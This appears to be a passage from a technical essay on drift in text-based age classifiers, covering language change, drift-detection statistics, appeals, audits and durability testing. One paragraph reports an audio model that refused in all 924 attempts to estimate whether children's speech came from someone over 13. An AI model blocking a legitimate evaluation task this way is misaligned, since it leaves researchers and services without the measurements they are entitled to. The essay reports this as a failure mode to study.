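Much more research covers classifiers that do other things with text, and most of it finds that they get worse over time, though by very different amounts. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) reports one of the worst declines, in a classifier that predicted which questions on the forum network Stack Exchange would interest users. Without retraining, the classifier's ROC-AUC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 in 52 weeks. ROC-AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a lower score means that the evidence the model uses has begun to indicate the wrong answer, as with the invented word under generational change.

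*Building for Tomorrow* (Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga, 2022) compared three collections spanning 6 to 19 years and found that classifiers of social media posts lost more accuracy over time than classifiers of book reviews, where the language is more stable. Chat messages are probably closer to social media in this respect.

The usual way of testing a classifier can hide this loss. Developers normally set aside a random part of their data for the test, so the training and test examples come from the same months. Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, measured the effect of this with 256,173 reader comments submitted to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. They trained classifiers to predict which comments the moderators had rejected. A classifier trained on comments from the whole period scored an F1 of 0.632 on the last eight months.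 Another, trained on the same number of comments but only from before those eight months, scored 0.590. The gap was 0.04 in November 2019 and 0.10 by June 2020. The pandemic began between those dates and brought in the word "corona", which readers wrote 3,019 times in March and April.

Justen and colleagues trained on one four-month block and tested on another. F1 fell by as much as 0.31 when the test block was later than the training block, but hardly at all when it was earlier. They suggest that news vocabulary accumulates, so later comments still contain the old words. Sap and colleagues measured their average error of 3.4 years on Facebook users from the same collection as the training data, so it too may be a best case.

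The loss also depends on how a model learned the language. Agarwal and Nenkova (2021), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, separate two questions that earlier studies had often run together. One is whether a model gets worse as time passes, which requires testing the same model on later and later data. The other is whether a newly trained model would do better, which requires testing an old and a new model on the same data. One of their tasks was to find the names of people, places and organisations in tweets. These are some of the F1 scores, out of 100:

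| Model | Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 | Trained on 2014, tested on 2019 | Trained on 2018, tested on 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 21.8 | 10.1 | 23.9 |
| GloVe | 55.2 | 54.1 | 63.0 |
| RoBERTa | 67.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 |

The first model learned only from the labelled tweets, and its score halved. GloVe and RoBERTa add knowledge of words from pretraining, which is earlier training on large amounts of other text. With GloVe the score barely changed, and with RoBERTa it rose by ten points. Agarwal and Nenkova conclude that pretrained models don't deteriorate over time but still benefit from retraining.

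A RoBERTa model trained on 2017 tweets scored 68.6 on tweets from 2018 and 78.3 on tweets from 2019, probably because the 2019 tweets were easier. An easier test year can hide deterioration, but measuring the gain from retraining avoids this problem because the old and retrained models are tested on the same tweets. That gain was 13.8 points without pretraining, 8.9 with GloVe and 2.2 with RoBERTa.

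This is encouraging, but it may not carry over to age classification. Agarwal and Nenkova deliberately chose tasks in which the right answer doesn't depend on the date. "Paris" was the name of a place in 2014 and still was in 2019, and pretraining helps a model recognise a name it never saw in the labelled tweets. In age classification, a word can keep its meaning while the people who write it go from 15 to 25, and a model can't learn that change from the word's meaning.

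Scores can also fall when the mix of examples changes. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on detecting hate speech in Reddit posts written between 2017 and 2022. GPT-4o's F1 for hateful posts dropped from 0.76 to 0.60, while its F1 for the other posts stayed at about 0.74. They argue that the models rely too much on old word associations, such as linking "gammon" with ham when it has become a political insult.

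The paper's own figures suggest another cause. One of the models, FLAN-T5-small, had an F1 of zero for hateful posts in every year, so it presumably labelled almost every post harmless. If so, its F1 for harmless posts implies that hateful posts fell from about half of the sample in 2017 to about 29% in 2022. With those shares, GPT-4o's scores mean that it caught about 81% of the hateful posts in both years, while the share of harmless posts it wrongly flagged rose from about 31% to 36%. Most of the drop in F1 would then be due to prior probability shift, and only a small part could be due to language change. An age classifier's F1 would drop in the same way if minors left the service, even if nobody changed how they wrote.

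Recent language models do not consistently do better or worse on newer material. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, sorted test questions by year and found that, on newer material, two versions of GPT-5.6 were worse at predicting scientific citations but better at answering questions about the news. They also trained small language models on web text from single years. These models did best on text from nearby years, and did worse on text written after their training year than on text written before it. Across 19 open models and 12 tasks, the latest year's score predicted the next year's with about a third less error than an average over all past years. By the same logic, an age classifier's accuracy at launch is a poor guide to its accuracy three years later.

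### New slang and current language models

An age classifier built on a large language model can still become outdated, even without a word list, because the model's training data ends on some date.

The test closest to teenage slang is in Mehta and Giunchiglia's *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language* (2025), which defines Generation Alpha as people born from 2010 on. The first author belonged to that generation and was about to start ninth grade when she presented the paper, according to 404 Media's *AI Models and Parents Don't Understand 'Let Him Cook'*. Mehta and Giunchiglia collected 100 expressions from games, social media and videos. They then tested whether 24 children aged 11 to 14, 18 parents, 12 professional moderators and four language models knew what each expression meant, how its meaning varied with context, and when it could be harmful.

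| Group | Meaning | Context | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 11–14 | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| Parents | 68% | 42% | 35% |
| Moderators | 72% | 45% | 38% |
| GPT-4 | 64% | 52% | 38% |
| Claude | 68% | 56% | 42% |
| Gemini | 62% | 49% | 36% |
| Llama 3 | 58% | 42% | 33% |

The models did about as well as the adults. They often missed the mockery in phrases such as "let him cook", which can encourage someone or mock someone who is about to fail. The children's scores were near-perfect, but this is less surprising given that the models were marked against children's own interpretations. The four models are also much less capable than those of late 2026. *The Evolution of Gen Alpha Slang* (2025) similarly tested four AI translation systems on over 100 slang terms and found that most of their errors came from translating literally.

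Newer models know more words but still don't keep up with changes in the language. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) collected 4,271 new Korean words, recorded the year each first appeared, and tested 21 models on words from before and after the end of each model's training data. Given only the word, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly defined 57.5% of the earlier words and 19.5% of the later ones, while Claude Sonnet 5 defined 40.8% and 11.2%. Five models examined more closely could each define only 13% to 30% of the words from the last year of their training data, presumably because little had yet been written with those words. Web search narrowed the gap but did not close it.

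Context helped a good deal. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the later words rose to 41.5% when it saw one sentence using the word. The commercial models averaged 83% on words from after their training when they only had to pick the right word to fill a gap in a sentence. Context also helped with English slang. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026) tested models on 1,024 sentences containing queer slang. Showing the models the sentence eliminated all completely wrong definitions in the sample that the researchers checked by hand.

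The Korean words came from news and official sources as well as chat, so these results aren't specific to teenagers. But colloquial words were the hardest. The commercial models defined 27% of them from the word alone, compared with 37% of institutional terms. About half of the colloquial words were blends or abbreviations, which leave out syllables that would reveal the meaning.

These tests all measure whether a model can interpret a word, but an age classifier needs to associate the word with the age of the people who use it. A model may work out from context that an unfamiliar word is praise without associating it with thirteen-year-olds, who are its main users. It may also interpret an old word correctly but still associate it with teenagers years after its users have grown up, because many articles in its training data call it teenage slang. Getting better at interpreting slang would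 then make the model more confident in that outdated association. A fair test would give a model messages from people of known age, written after its training ended, and compare its errors with those on older messages.

Systems that look mainly for signs of life stage, such as Zhang and colleagues' system, avoid some of the effects of language change. But school life changes too, and a model can use a new exam or homework app as a clue only if it recognises the name.

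### When users adapt to the classifier

A classifier can itself cause people to change how they write. Agarwal and Nenkova give the example of spam detection, where senders change their wording because a filter exists, though they note that most language change has other causes. People who know that a service judges their age by their writing have a similar reason to write differently.

In the earlier example, 40% of 15-year-olds and 20% of 25-year-olds use a certain word. If half of the 15-year-olds who use it leave it out when writing to the chatbot, because they want the adult rules, both figures become 20% and the word no longer distinguishes the two ages. The share of minors the classifier misses rises from 60% to 80%. This is a change in p(x|y), just like ordinary language change, but it can happen in weeks and only on this service. The same teenagers still use the word with their friends,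 so a company that tracked teenage language on social media would see no change.

Adults may adapt as well. An adult mistakenly flagged as a minor once may start to write more stiffly or avoid mentioning school. This lowers the number of flagged adults but also changes how the service's adult users write. A few adults may prefer to be taken for minors, since accounts under ChatGPT's teen rules have no advertising.

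How much users change their writing to avoid the classifier depends on what they know and how much they care. A spammer can send thousands of messages and see which get through, whereas most teenagers will notice only that the rules on their account have changed. They may guess wrong about the reason. If they think their slang revealed their age when it was really the hours they were online, changing their style will have no effect.

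Some signals are also easier to change than others. A user can drop a slang word without losing anything, but a pupil who wants help with homework has to describe it.

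## Detecting drift when true ages are mostly unknown

The direct way to check whether an age classifier has become stale is to compare its decisions with users' true ages, but a company uses the classifier because it doesn't know those ages. It can monitor the words people write and the classifier's scores, and pay to learn some true ages. Monitoring is cheap, but the number of missed minors can grow a great deal without any visible change in the words or scores.

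### Monitoring what users write

Counting words needs no ages at all. Suppose a company samples 10,000 accounts in January and finds that 2,000 of them used a certain word. In June it samples another 10,000, and 2,150 used it. A chi-squared test compares these counts with those expected if nothing had changed, here 2,075 in each month:

X² = sum of (observed − expected)² ÷ expected

The sum covers users and non-users of the word in both months and comes to 6.8. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the company raises an alarm. But if it tracks 1,000 words, about 50 will pass 3.84 by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of words, which raises the threshold to about 16.4, so this word no longer sets off an alarm.

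Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of testing all the inputs together. One uses a domain classifier, a model that learns to tell old data from new. A company would train it on half of the messages from January and June and test it on the other half. If it names the right month significantly more than half the time, the messages have changed. Another test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is large when messages from the same month resemble each other more than they resemble messages from the other month:

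MMD² = average similarity within January + average similarity within June − 2 × average similarity between the months

To set the alarm threshold, the company shuffles the month labels many times and recalculates the value each time. It raises an alarm if the value from the real labels exceeds 95% of the values from shuffled labels.

Changes in vocabulary do give some information about accuracy. Alkhalifa and colleagues found that a score for how familiar one year's language is, given another year's, helps predict how well a classifier will hold up over time. But tests on words also flag harmless changes. For example, during a World Cup, a domain classifier could identify June's messages just from mentions of football.

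They can also miss a harmful change. In the earlier example, 40% of 15-year-olds and 20% of 25-year-olds used a word, and the service had the same number of users of each age. If the two percentages swapped, the word would become a sign of the older group, but 30% of these users would still use it. If the rest of their writing stayed the same, no test on the messages alone could detect the swap.

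Rabanser and colleagues suggest a way to judge whether a detected change is harmful. The company obtains true labels for the examples that the domain classifier most confidently identifies as new, then checks how often the original model gets them wrong. For an age classifier, that means verifying the ages of the people whose writing looks most like June's. This requires few true ages, but these people aren't typical users, so the result can serve as a warning but not as an estimate of the overall error rate.

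### Monitoring the scores

A company can also test the classifier's scores. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses F(z), the share of accounts with a score of z or lower, and finds the score at which this share has changed most:

Z = largest value of |F_launch(z) − F_now(z)|

With 10,000 accounts from each date, the usual 5% threshold for Z is about 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points. With a million from each date, it falls to 0.19 percentage points, so a large service will get alarms about changes too small to matter.

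Rabanser and colleagues found that testing the outputs of an already trained classifier for drift worked best overall, better than testing the raw inputs. This makes sense because a change that doesn't affect the scores can't affect the decisions based on them. But their main experiments used small images of digits and objects, altered by adding noise or removing part of a class, so they didn't test changes such as people keeping their slang as they grow up.

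The simplest way to detect drift is to track only the share of accounts that the classifier flags as minors. That share can also change because the mix of users has changed, such as when more minors sign up at the start of the school year.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, showed how to estimate a new mix of classes, such as age groups, without new labels. In their example, a model that normally flags pneumonia on about 0.1% of patients' chest X-rays flags it on 5% one January. If pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray, the model's known error rates are enough to work out from that 5% how many patients have it.

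For an age classifier, the calculation starts from the two groups that make up the flagged accounts:

flagged share = share of minors × detection rate + share of adults × false-flag rate

The detection rate is the share of minors the classifier catches, and the false-flag rate is the share of adults it wrongly flags. Since the shares of minors and adults add up to 1, this gives:

share of minors = (flagged share − false-flag rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-flag rate)

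At launch, the invented service with a million accounts caught 88% of minors and wrongly flagged 5% of adults. If it flags 17.45% of accounts one September, the estimated share of minors is (0.1745 − 0.05) ÷ (0.88 − 0.05), or 15%. The company raises an alarm when a two-sample test finds that the flagged share has changed. With a weak classifier, the estimate is much less reliable. If the detection rate is 30% and the false-flag rate 20%, the formula divides by 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes an error of ten points in the estimated share of minors.

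The method assumes that p(x|y) is fixed, meaning that people of a given age still write as they did at launch. Language change breaks this assumption. If the detection rate falls to 80% and nothing else changes, the flagged share drops from 13.3% to 12.5%, and the formula gives 9% minors. The company would conclude that about a tenth of its minors had left, when they were all still there and the classifier was missing 8,000 more of them than before.

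### More missed minors at the same flag rate

The flagged share may not change at all. Suppose the detection rate falls to 80% and the false-flag rate rises to 5.89%:

| | At launch | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Minors flagged | 88,000 | 80,000 |
| Adults flagged | 45,000 | 53,010 |
| Share of all accounts flagged | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Estimated share of minors | 10% | 10% |
| Missed minors | 12,000 | 20,000 |

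The classifier now misses two-thirds more minors, but the company sees it flag the same share of users as before. Label-shift estimation still puts the share of minors at 10%, which happens to be correct and makes the system look healthy.

The two changes would cancel exactly only by coincidence, but generational change tends to make them offset each other because it leads the classifier to flag more adults and fewer minors. This service has nine adults for every minor, so a rise of less than one percentage point in the false-flag rate makes up for an eight-point fall in the detection rate.

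A test on the whole distribution of scores might still raise an alarm, because scores can change without crossing the threshold, but it wouldn't show whether the classifier had become worse. A flagged share of 13.3% also fits a better classifier that catches 96% of minors and wrongly flags 4.1% of adults.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, try to detect harmful changes with a second model that predicts the size of the first model's error on each case. They train it on cases with known answers and choose a cut-off that separates high predicted errors from low ones. They then track the share of new cases above the cut-off and raise an alarm when that share exceeds the rate of high errors at launch by more than a set tolerance plus a margin for chance.

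The second model doesn't have to be very good. In tests on data such as house prices and bicycle hire, it explained less than 30% of the variation in errors but picked out between 40% and 90% of the cases with high errors. The researchers created the shifts by leaving certain kinds of cases out of the first model's training and gradually bringing them back.

The bound on false alarms holds only if the second model doesn't wrongly flag more good predictions than it did at launch. For an age classifier, missed alarms are a greater concern. The second model might learn that the classifier often fails on short messages, and so predict more errors if short messages became more common. But like the classifier, it was trained on messages from the launch year, so it can't account for a word that has since passed from fifteen-year-olds to twenty-five-year-olds.

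### Tracking errors with true ages

With a steady supply of true ages, a company can track the errors themselves. Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, describe a widely used method, often called DDM. After i cases with known answers, let p be the share that the model got wrong. Its standard deviation is:

s = √(p(1 − p) ÷ i)

The software stores p and s as p_min and s_min whenever p + s reaches a new low. It gives a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2 × s_min, and declares drift when p + s reaches p_min + 3 × s_min.

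The invented service misclassifies 5.7% of accounts at launch and 7.3% after the change in the table. If it has checked the true ages of 10,000 random accounts by the time the language changes, s_min is about 0.23 percentage points. DDM would need roughly 4,500 more such accounts to declare drift, partly because p still includes all the results from before the change, when the error rate was lower.

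This makes DDM better suited to sudden changes than to slow ones. In one of Gama and colleagues' tests with a sudden change, DDM cut a neural network's final error rate from 35.1% to 0.2%. In their test with gradual change, it cut the network's error rate only from 23.3% to 22.5%, although it cut a decision tree's from 20.5% to 10.9%. Language change is usually closer to the gradual case.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced in 2007, compares recent results with older ones instead of averaging everything. It keeps a window of results and tries splitting it into an older and a newer part at different points. If the error rates of the two parts differ by more than a threshold ε, it raises an alarm and drops the older part. In its simplest form, the threshold is:

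ε = √(ln(4n ÷ δ) ÷ 2m), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of results in the two parts, n is their total, and δ sets the tolerance for false alarms. With 2,000 minors in each part and δ at 0.05, the threshold is about 8 percentage points, so a rise in the miss rate from 12% to 20% would be just large enough to detect. A slower rise might have to continue for years before the two parts differed that much.

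DDM and ADWIN can miss an important change if the company uses them to monitor the overall error rate. Suppose the service misses 8,000 more minors but wrongly flags 8,000 fewer adults. The total stays at 57,000 misclassified accounts, so neither method raises an alarm. The company should run one detector on minors and another on adults.

### Checking every week without false alarms

If a company repeats an ordinary drift test every week, and each test independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents a sequential test that avoids this problem. It limits the chance of any false alarm over the whole period of use, however often the company checks.

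From cases with known answers at launch, the company calculates an upper bound U on the original error rate. As new answers come in, it updates a lower bound L on the average error rate since launch. The alarm rule is:

L > U + tolerance

The tolerance is the largest increase the company is willing to ignore. If U has a 2.5% chance of being too low, and L has a 2.5% chance of ever being too high, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The test doesn't depend on how the data change, and it ignores changes that don't affect the error rate, such as a month when more people write about football.

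Such guarantees require many labels. Suppose the service knows the true ages of 1,000 minors from launch, and its classifier missed 12% of them. With Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest way to calculate the bound, U is 16.3%. With a tolerance of two points, L has to exceed 18.3%. If the true miss rate is now 20%, even a single check with the same inequality would need about 6,300 more minors of known age. Podkopaev and Ramdas reduce this number by using tighter bounds that account for how much the results vary.

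The average since launch also hides recent changes. After two years at 12% and one at 20%, the average miss rate is only 14.7%. To address this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at each point in time and raising an alarm when any test does. A company that does this should look at the average time between false alarms, since the original bound applies to a single test.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of true labels by combining them with a second model's guesses. A company could have a slower, more expensive model guess the ages behind 100,000 accounts, and verify the ages behind 1,000 others. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

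estimated error = error on the 100,000 according to the guesses + (error on the 1,000 according to true ages − error on the 1,000 according to the guesses)

If these three figures are 9%, 7% and 8.5%, the estimated error is 7.5%. The part in brackets corrects for bad guesses, so the estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor. A weight on the guesses limits how much noise they add. The alarm rule is the same as Podkopaev and Ramdas's, but better guesses give narrower bounds and an earlier alarm. The researchers tested the method on images, language models and a telecommunications task. The method still needs some true labels in every round, from accounts that represent the rest.

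### What appeals leave out

Most of the true ages a company receives come from appeals. These are not a representative sample, because adults flagged as minors have a reason to verify their age and minors the classifier missed don't. OpenAI doesn't show the option to verify in the age settings of ChatGPT accounts it already identifies as 18 or over.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which true answers become known. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of predicting heart problems, notes that medicine has long had the same problem, called verification bias. If doctors order the definitive test only for patients who already seem ill, they learn little about the ill patients they send home. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data available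 for judging a new system come from the system it is supposed to improve.

Suppose half of all wrongly flagged adults on the invented service appeal successfully. That makes 22,500 successful appeals at launch and about 26,500 after the change in the table. The company sees the 4,000 additional appeals but none of the 8,000 additional missed minors. It might then raise the threshold to avoid wrongly flagging adults, and miss even more minors.

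Appeals can also fall while the classifier gets worse. In the earlier example of a word that went out of fashion in both age groups, the classifier wrongly flagged half as many adults but missed 80% of minors instead of 60%. Appeals would have halved, and the company might have concluded that the classifier had improved.

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, has recommended that services track how many appeals they receive and how many they uphold, according to *Online Safety*, a summary by the law firm RPC. These numbers are useful because wrongly flagging adults is a problem. Ofcom also recommends monitoring performance more generally, but appeals can't show how many minors a classifier misses.

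OpenAI doesn't run age prediction on verified accounts. This protects users' privacy, but the company then can't use the accounts with the most reliable ages to check the next version of its classifier.

### Auditing a random sample

A company can learn about missed minors by verifying the ages of randomly chosen users, including those it has never flagged. To measure a miss rate m to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, it needs about this many minors:

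n = 1.96² × m(1 − m) ÷ d²

For a miss rate of 12% and a margin of two percentage points, n is about 1,000 minors. Only one user in ten is a minor, so the service has to check about 10,000 accounts to find that many. A margin of one point takes four times as many accounts. Detecting a large change takes fewer checks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 12% to 20%, the service needs about 330 minors, or 3,300 accounts, in each of two audits.

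An audit of 1,000 minors won't show much about any one birth cohort. If the minors are spread evenly over ages 13 to 17, the audit includes about 200 people of each age, and the margin of error for each age is 4.5 points. The newest thirteen-year-olds may need a separate audit because the classifier was not trained on their language.

Checking mainly the accounts with borderline scores, where errors are most common, can bias the estimate of the classifier's overall error rate. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulates this kind of selection, along with purely random selection and selection of the clearest cases. A company can correct for the bias if it knows each account's chance of selection. If it checked a borderline account with a probability of 10% and a clear one with a probability of 1%, each clear account it checked should count ten times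 as much as a borderline one. But language change can give minors clearly adult scores, and the estimate for those minors would then rest on very few people.

The age check used to audit the classifier has to be extremely accurate. Suppose the company uses selfies, and the software misclassifies 2% of adults as under 18 but makes no other mistakes. An audit of 10,000 accounts would include 1,000 real minors, of whom the classifier missed 120, and 180 adults whom the selfie check misclassified as minors. If the two systems' errors are independent, the classifier correctly treated 171 of these adults as adults, but the audit would count them as missed minors. The measured miss rate would be 291 out of 1,180, or 25%, when the true rate is 12%. Identity documents would avoid most of these errors, but many teenagers don't have them, and asking for them is more intrusive.

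Many people will also refuse. TechRadar reported that some adults whom ChatGPT had wrongly put in teen mode saw verification as an invasion of privacy, and they at least had something to gain from it. A missed minor has something to lose. Suppose 60% of the minors under the teen rules agree to an audit, but only 30% of the missed ones do:

| | True miss rate | Miss rate in the audit |
|---|---|---|
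| At launch | 12% | 6.4% |
| Later | 20% | 11.1% |
| Later, if only 15% of missed minors agree | 20% | 5.9% |

The audit's figures are much too low, but they still show the rise as long as the same share of each group agrees to take part each time. If missed minors become more reluctant to take part, the classifier appears to have improved even if it hasn't.

Refusals depend on whether a user is hiding their age, so the company can't correct for them as it could if they depended only on things it could see, such as the age of the account. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that this kind of selection is hard to remove because nobody can adjust for a factor they can't observe. The company could report a range for the miss rate, with the low end calculated as if no refuser were a missed minor and the high end as if all of them were. With a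 high refusal rate, that range would be too wide to be useful.

Making the audit compulsory would solve this, but about 9,000 of the 10,000 people would be adults who have to identify themselves only so that the service can test its classifier. An outside company could limit the harm by comparing true ages with the classifier's decisions and passing on only the totals. The service then wouldn't learn which minors the classifier had missed, so it would leave them under the adult rules. If it learned who they were and changed their rules, missed minors would have more reason to refuse the next audit.

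Regulation may force companies to face these costs. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) examined methods including age inference, which estimates a user's age from their activity and behaviour on a service. It found that the performance of age inference varied and that some social media services may have failed to identify large numbers of children. Ofcom says services that rely on inference should replace or supplement it unless they can show with reliable evidence that it is highly effective. A service probably could not provide such evidence without knowing the true ages of some users it had classed as adults.

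### Panels and minors discovered later

A panel of volunteers with known birth dates is cheaper than a random audit, because the company can recruit 1,000 minors, with their parents' consent, instead of checking 10,000 accounts to find them. Running the classifier regularly on their messages shows whether the miss rate is changing. Panel members who turn 18 remain useful because their messages show whether the classifier still flags them as minors. If members are evenly spread over ages 13 to 17, about a fifth turn 18 each year, so the company has to recruit about 200 new 13-year-olds to replace them.

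A teenager who secretly uses an adult account is unlikely to join a panel that requires a parent's signature. Members may also write differently because they know someone is studying their messages. A panel can therefore show that teenage language has moved away from what the classifier learned, but not how many minors the service is missing.

Services that allow teenagers already have a larger group of this kind, the users who gave an age under 18 at sign-up. The company could run the classifier on their messages with the stated age hidden and see how often it misses them. These users have no reason to disguise their writing, so the test would detect ordinary language change but not attempts to evade the classifier.

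A company may also discover that some users it treated as adults were minors. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* describes one such case, in which a linked teenager's account moves to adult status too early and the teenager then verifies that they are under 18. Someone might mention their eighteenth birthday in 2028, which would mean they were a minor in 2026. The company could then look up how the classifier scored their 2026 messages.

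These cases are real missed minors, whom appeals leave out. But their number depends on how often parents intervene or users mention a birthday, so a rise may only mean that the company is finding more of them. They can also take years to appear, since a thirteen-year-old whom the service misses this year may not mention turning 18 for another five years. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test can handle delayed answers, but it can't make up for minors whom the company never identifies.

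### Telling language change from a broken system

Even a well-measured rise in errors may come from broken software rather than a change in language. Stewart, Kraus and colleagues came across three such software failures while testing whether language models can tell a child's age from speech (*Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, November 2026). They used recordings of 28 children aged 5 to 10 and of 250 pupils aged about 8 to 11. For each recording, they asked the models whether the speaker was over 13, whether the speaker was over 18, and how old the speaker was.

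At first, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash estimated an average age of 36.8 for children whose average age was 7.4. It described some of them as having the resonant voices of mature adults. A software library had encoded each recording twice, so the model received an unreadable string of characters instead of sound. The researchers spent months changing sample rates and background noise before they found the fault in the library, which all of these tests used. After an update, the estimate for one seven-year-old dropped from 48 to 7.

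Another failure began when OpenAI retired the audio model in use and replaced it. On the recordings of the 28 children, the new model refused in all 924 attempts to say whether the speaker was over 13. When the prompt asked for an age, the output was sometimes an offer to help and a request for the recording, which the model had already received. The error rate on these children would be 0% if a service treated every refusal as a child and 100% if it treated every refusal as an adult, so neither figure would measure the model's ability to judge age.

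The models also contradicted themselves in 264 of 8,340 pairs of answers (3.2%), answering that the speaker was over 18 but not over 13. A company can count such contradictions without knowing anyone's age, so the count is a useful addition to the other monitors. It can't reveal a model whose answers are wrong but consistent with each other, though.

Stewart and colleagues say that standard monitoring would have missed all three failures, because none produced an error message or a change in format. That is true of checks for errors and format, but a test on the distribution of scores should easily detect an average estimate that jumps from 7 to 37, or a model that suddenly stops answering, if the system worked properly before. If the fault is present at launch, as the encoding fault was, the bad results become the baseline and no drift monitor will raise an alarm.

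A fixed set of old messages from people of known age can help to distinguish changes in the software or model from changes in language or users. The company sends the same messages through the live system every week. If their scores change, the cause is in the software or the model, because the messages haven't changed. If their scores stay the same while errors on new messages rise, the language or the mix of users has probably changed. The test messages have to take the same path as real ones, starting in the app, because a fault such as cutting off long messages could occur at any step. Stewart and colleagues also recommend recording software versions, model names and test dates, and repeating tests on a schedule.

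Ofcom's *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* (2024) asks services to monitor machine-learning systems regularly to ensure that they produce reproducible results, and to find and fix the root cause of unexpected ones. A classifier can produce reproducible results and still be out of date, because it can give the same message the same score every year while the people who write such messages grow older.

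Stewart and colleagues also gave the models written transcripts of what the 8- to 11-year-olds had said, which is closer to the task of a text classifier. The table shows how often each model answered that the child was over 13:

| Model | Audio, 30 seconds | Transcript, 30 seconds | Transcript, 6 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.6% | 51.7% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o | 2.5% | 51.7% | 12.0% |
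| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 5.0% | 1.6% | 1.2% |

From the longer transcripts, Gemini and GPT-4o each classed more than half of the children as over 13. Nemotron seems to have done far better, but its age estimates averaged 14.9 years from the longer transcripts and 22.4 from the shorter ones. Every child in the study was under 13, so a model that classed every child as under 13 would have had a perfect score. The children were also speaking in class rather than typing to a chatbot, which may have made their words sound more like schoolwork and less like a child's. Language change after launch did not cause these errors, so a company that monitored only for change would miss them.

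## Choosing signals and updating the classifier

A company can choose which signals its classifier relies on and update the classifier when those signals go out of date as teenagers change how they write.

### Which signals last

The table compares three kinds of text signal. The ratings are rough judgements based on the studies described so far.

| Signal | Strength now | Expected lifetime | Ease of imitation |
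|---|---|---|---|
| Life-stage content (exams, curfews, rent) | Strong, but missing from many messages | Long, unless schools or work change | Moderate |
| General style (function words, sentence length, stretched spelling) | Weak per word, but present in nearly every message | Probably long | Hard by hand, easy with a rewriting tool |
| Particular slang words | Strong for the people who use them | Often a few years or less | Easy |

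Dropping slang makes a classifier less accurate at first, so whether to drop it depends on how often the company retrains. Suppose a classifier that uses slang catches 88% of minors at launch and loses four percentage points a year, while one without slang catches 82% and loses one point a year. After two years, both catch the same share. If the company retrains every year, it should keep the slang. If it retrains every five years, it will catch more minors on average without slang (79.5% against 78%).

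The closest evidence comes from comparing types of model. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, trained image classifiers to tell male from female students in a century of American yearbook portraits. Convolutional networks, which pick up fine local detail, were about 93% accurate on portraits from their training period but only 79% accurate on later ones. The simplest network fell less, from 69% to about 62%. The convolutional networks were therefore still about 17 points ahead on later portraits on average, and they lost their lead only over the longest gaps, although Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the model with the best score at training time is often the least robust. Alkhalifa and colleagues likewise found that the text classifier that did best on text from its own period usually stayed the best later. These results favour keeping strong signals and retraining often,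 though neither study covers a marker that comes to indicate the opposite age group.

A company can sometimes make a short-lived signal last longer by measuring the habit behind it. For example, the classifier can count words with a letter repeated three or more times instead of listing "niiiice", and count informal words that were rare two years ago instead of listing this year's slang. If teenagers always use more new slang than adults, the second count should remain useful when the words change. It will also pick up the names of new games and apps, so it needs testing like any other signal.

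Generational markers need a different approach because they indicate birth year rather than age. A model that learns in 2026 that a word is typical of people born in 2010 can still use that word in 2030, when those people are 20. It will need other markers for the new thirteen-year-olds. The company also has to establish that the word is generational, which takes years.

Life-stage content is a reliable sign of age only as long as school and work stay much the same. Fewer teenagers will bring worksheets to a chatbot if schools replace homework with work done in class, and more adults will mention exams if more people retrain in their thirties.

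### Testing durability before release

The survey *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015) notes that age-prediction experiments usually use data from a single point in time. Their accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence of how long a classifier will stay accurate. Randomly splitting several years of messages into training and test sets also hides any loss of accuracy over time, as it did with the German newspaper comments, and can put the same people in both sets.

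A better test trains one model on older messages and tries it on four groups of people it has never seen. Here, the training data are messages from 2022 to 2024 by people born in 2009 or earlier:

| Test | Birth years | Message years | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people only | 2009 or earlier | 2022–2024 | 13 and over |
| Later year | 2009 or earlier | 2026 | 17 and over |
| Later birth cohorts | 2010–2011 | 2023–2024 | 13–14 |
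| Both | 2010–2013 | 2026 | 13–16 |

The ages differ between rows, so the company should compare people of the same age. If the classifier misses 12% of fourteen-year-olds in the first row and 25% in the last, it is unlikely to stay accurate for two years. The rows can't fully separate the effects of birth year and calendar year, but the last row is the closest to conditions after release. After the test, the company should train the released version on all the data, or it will already be two years out of date at release.

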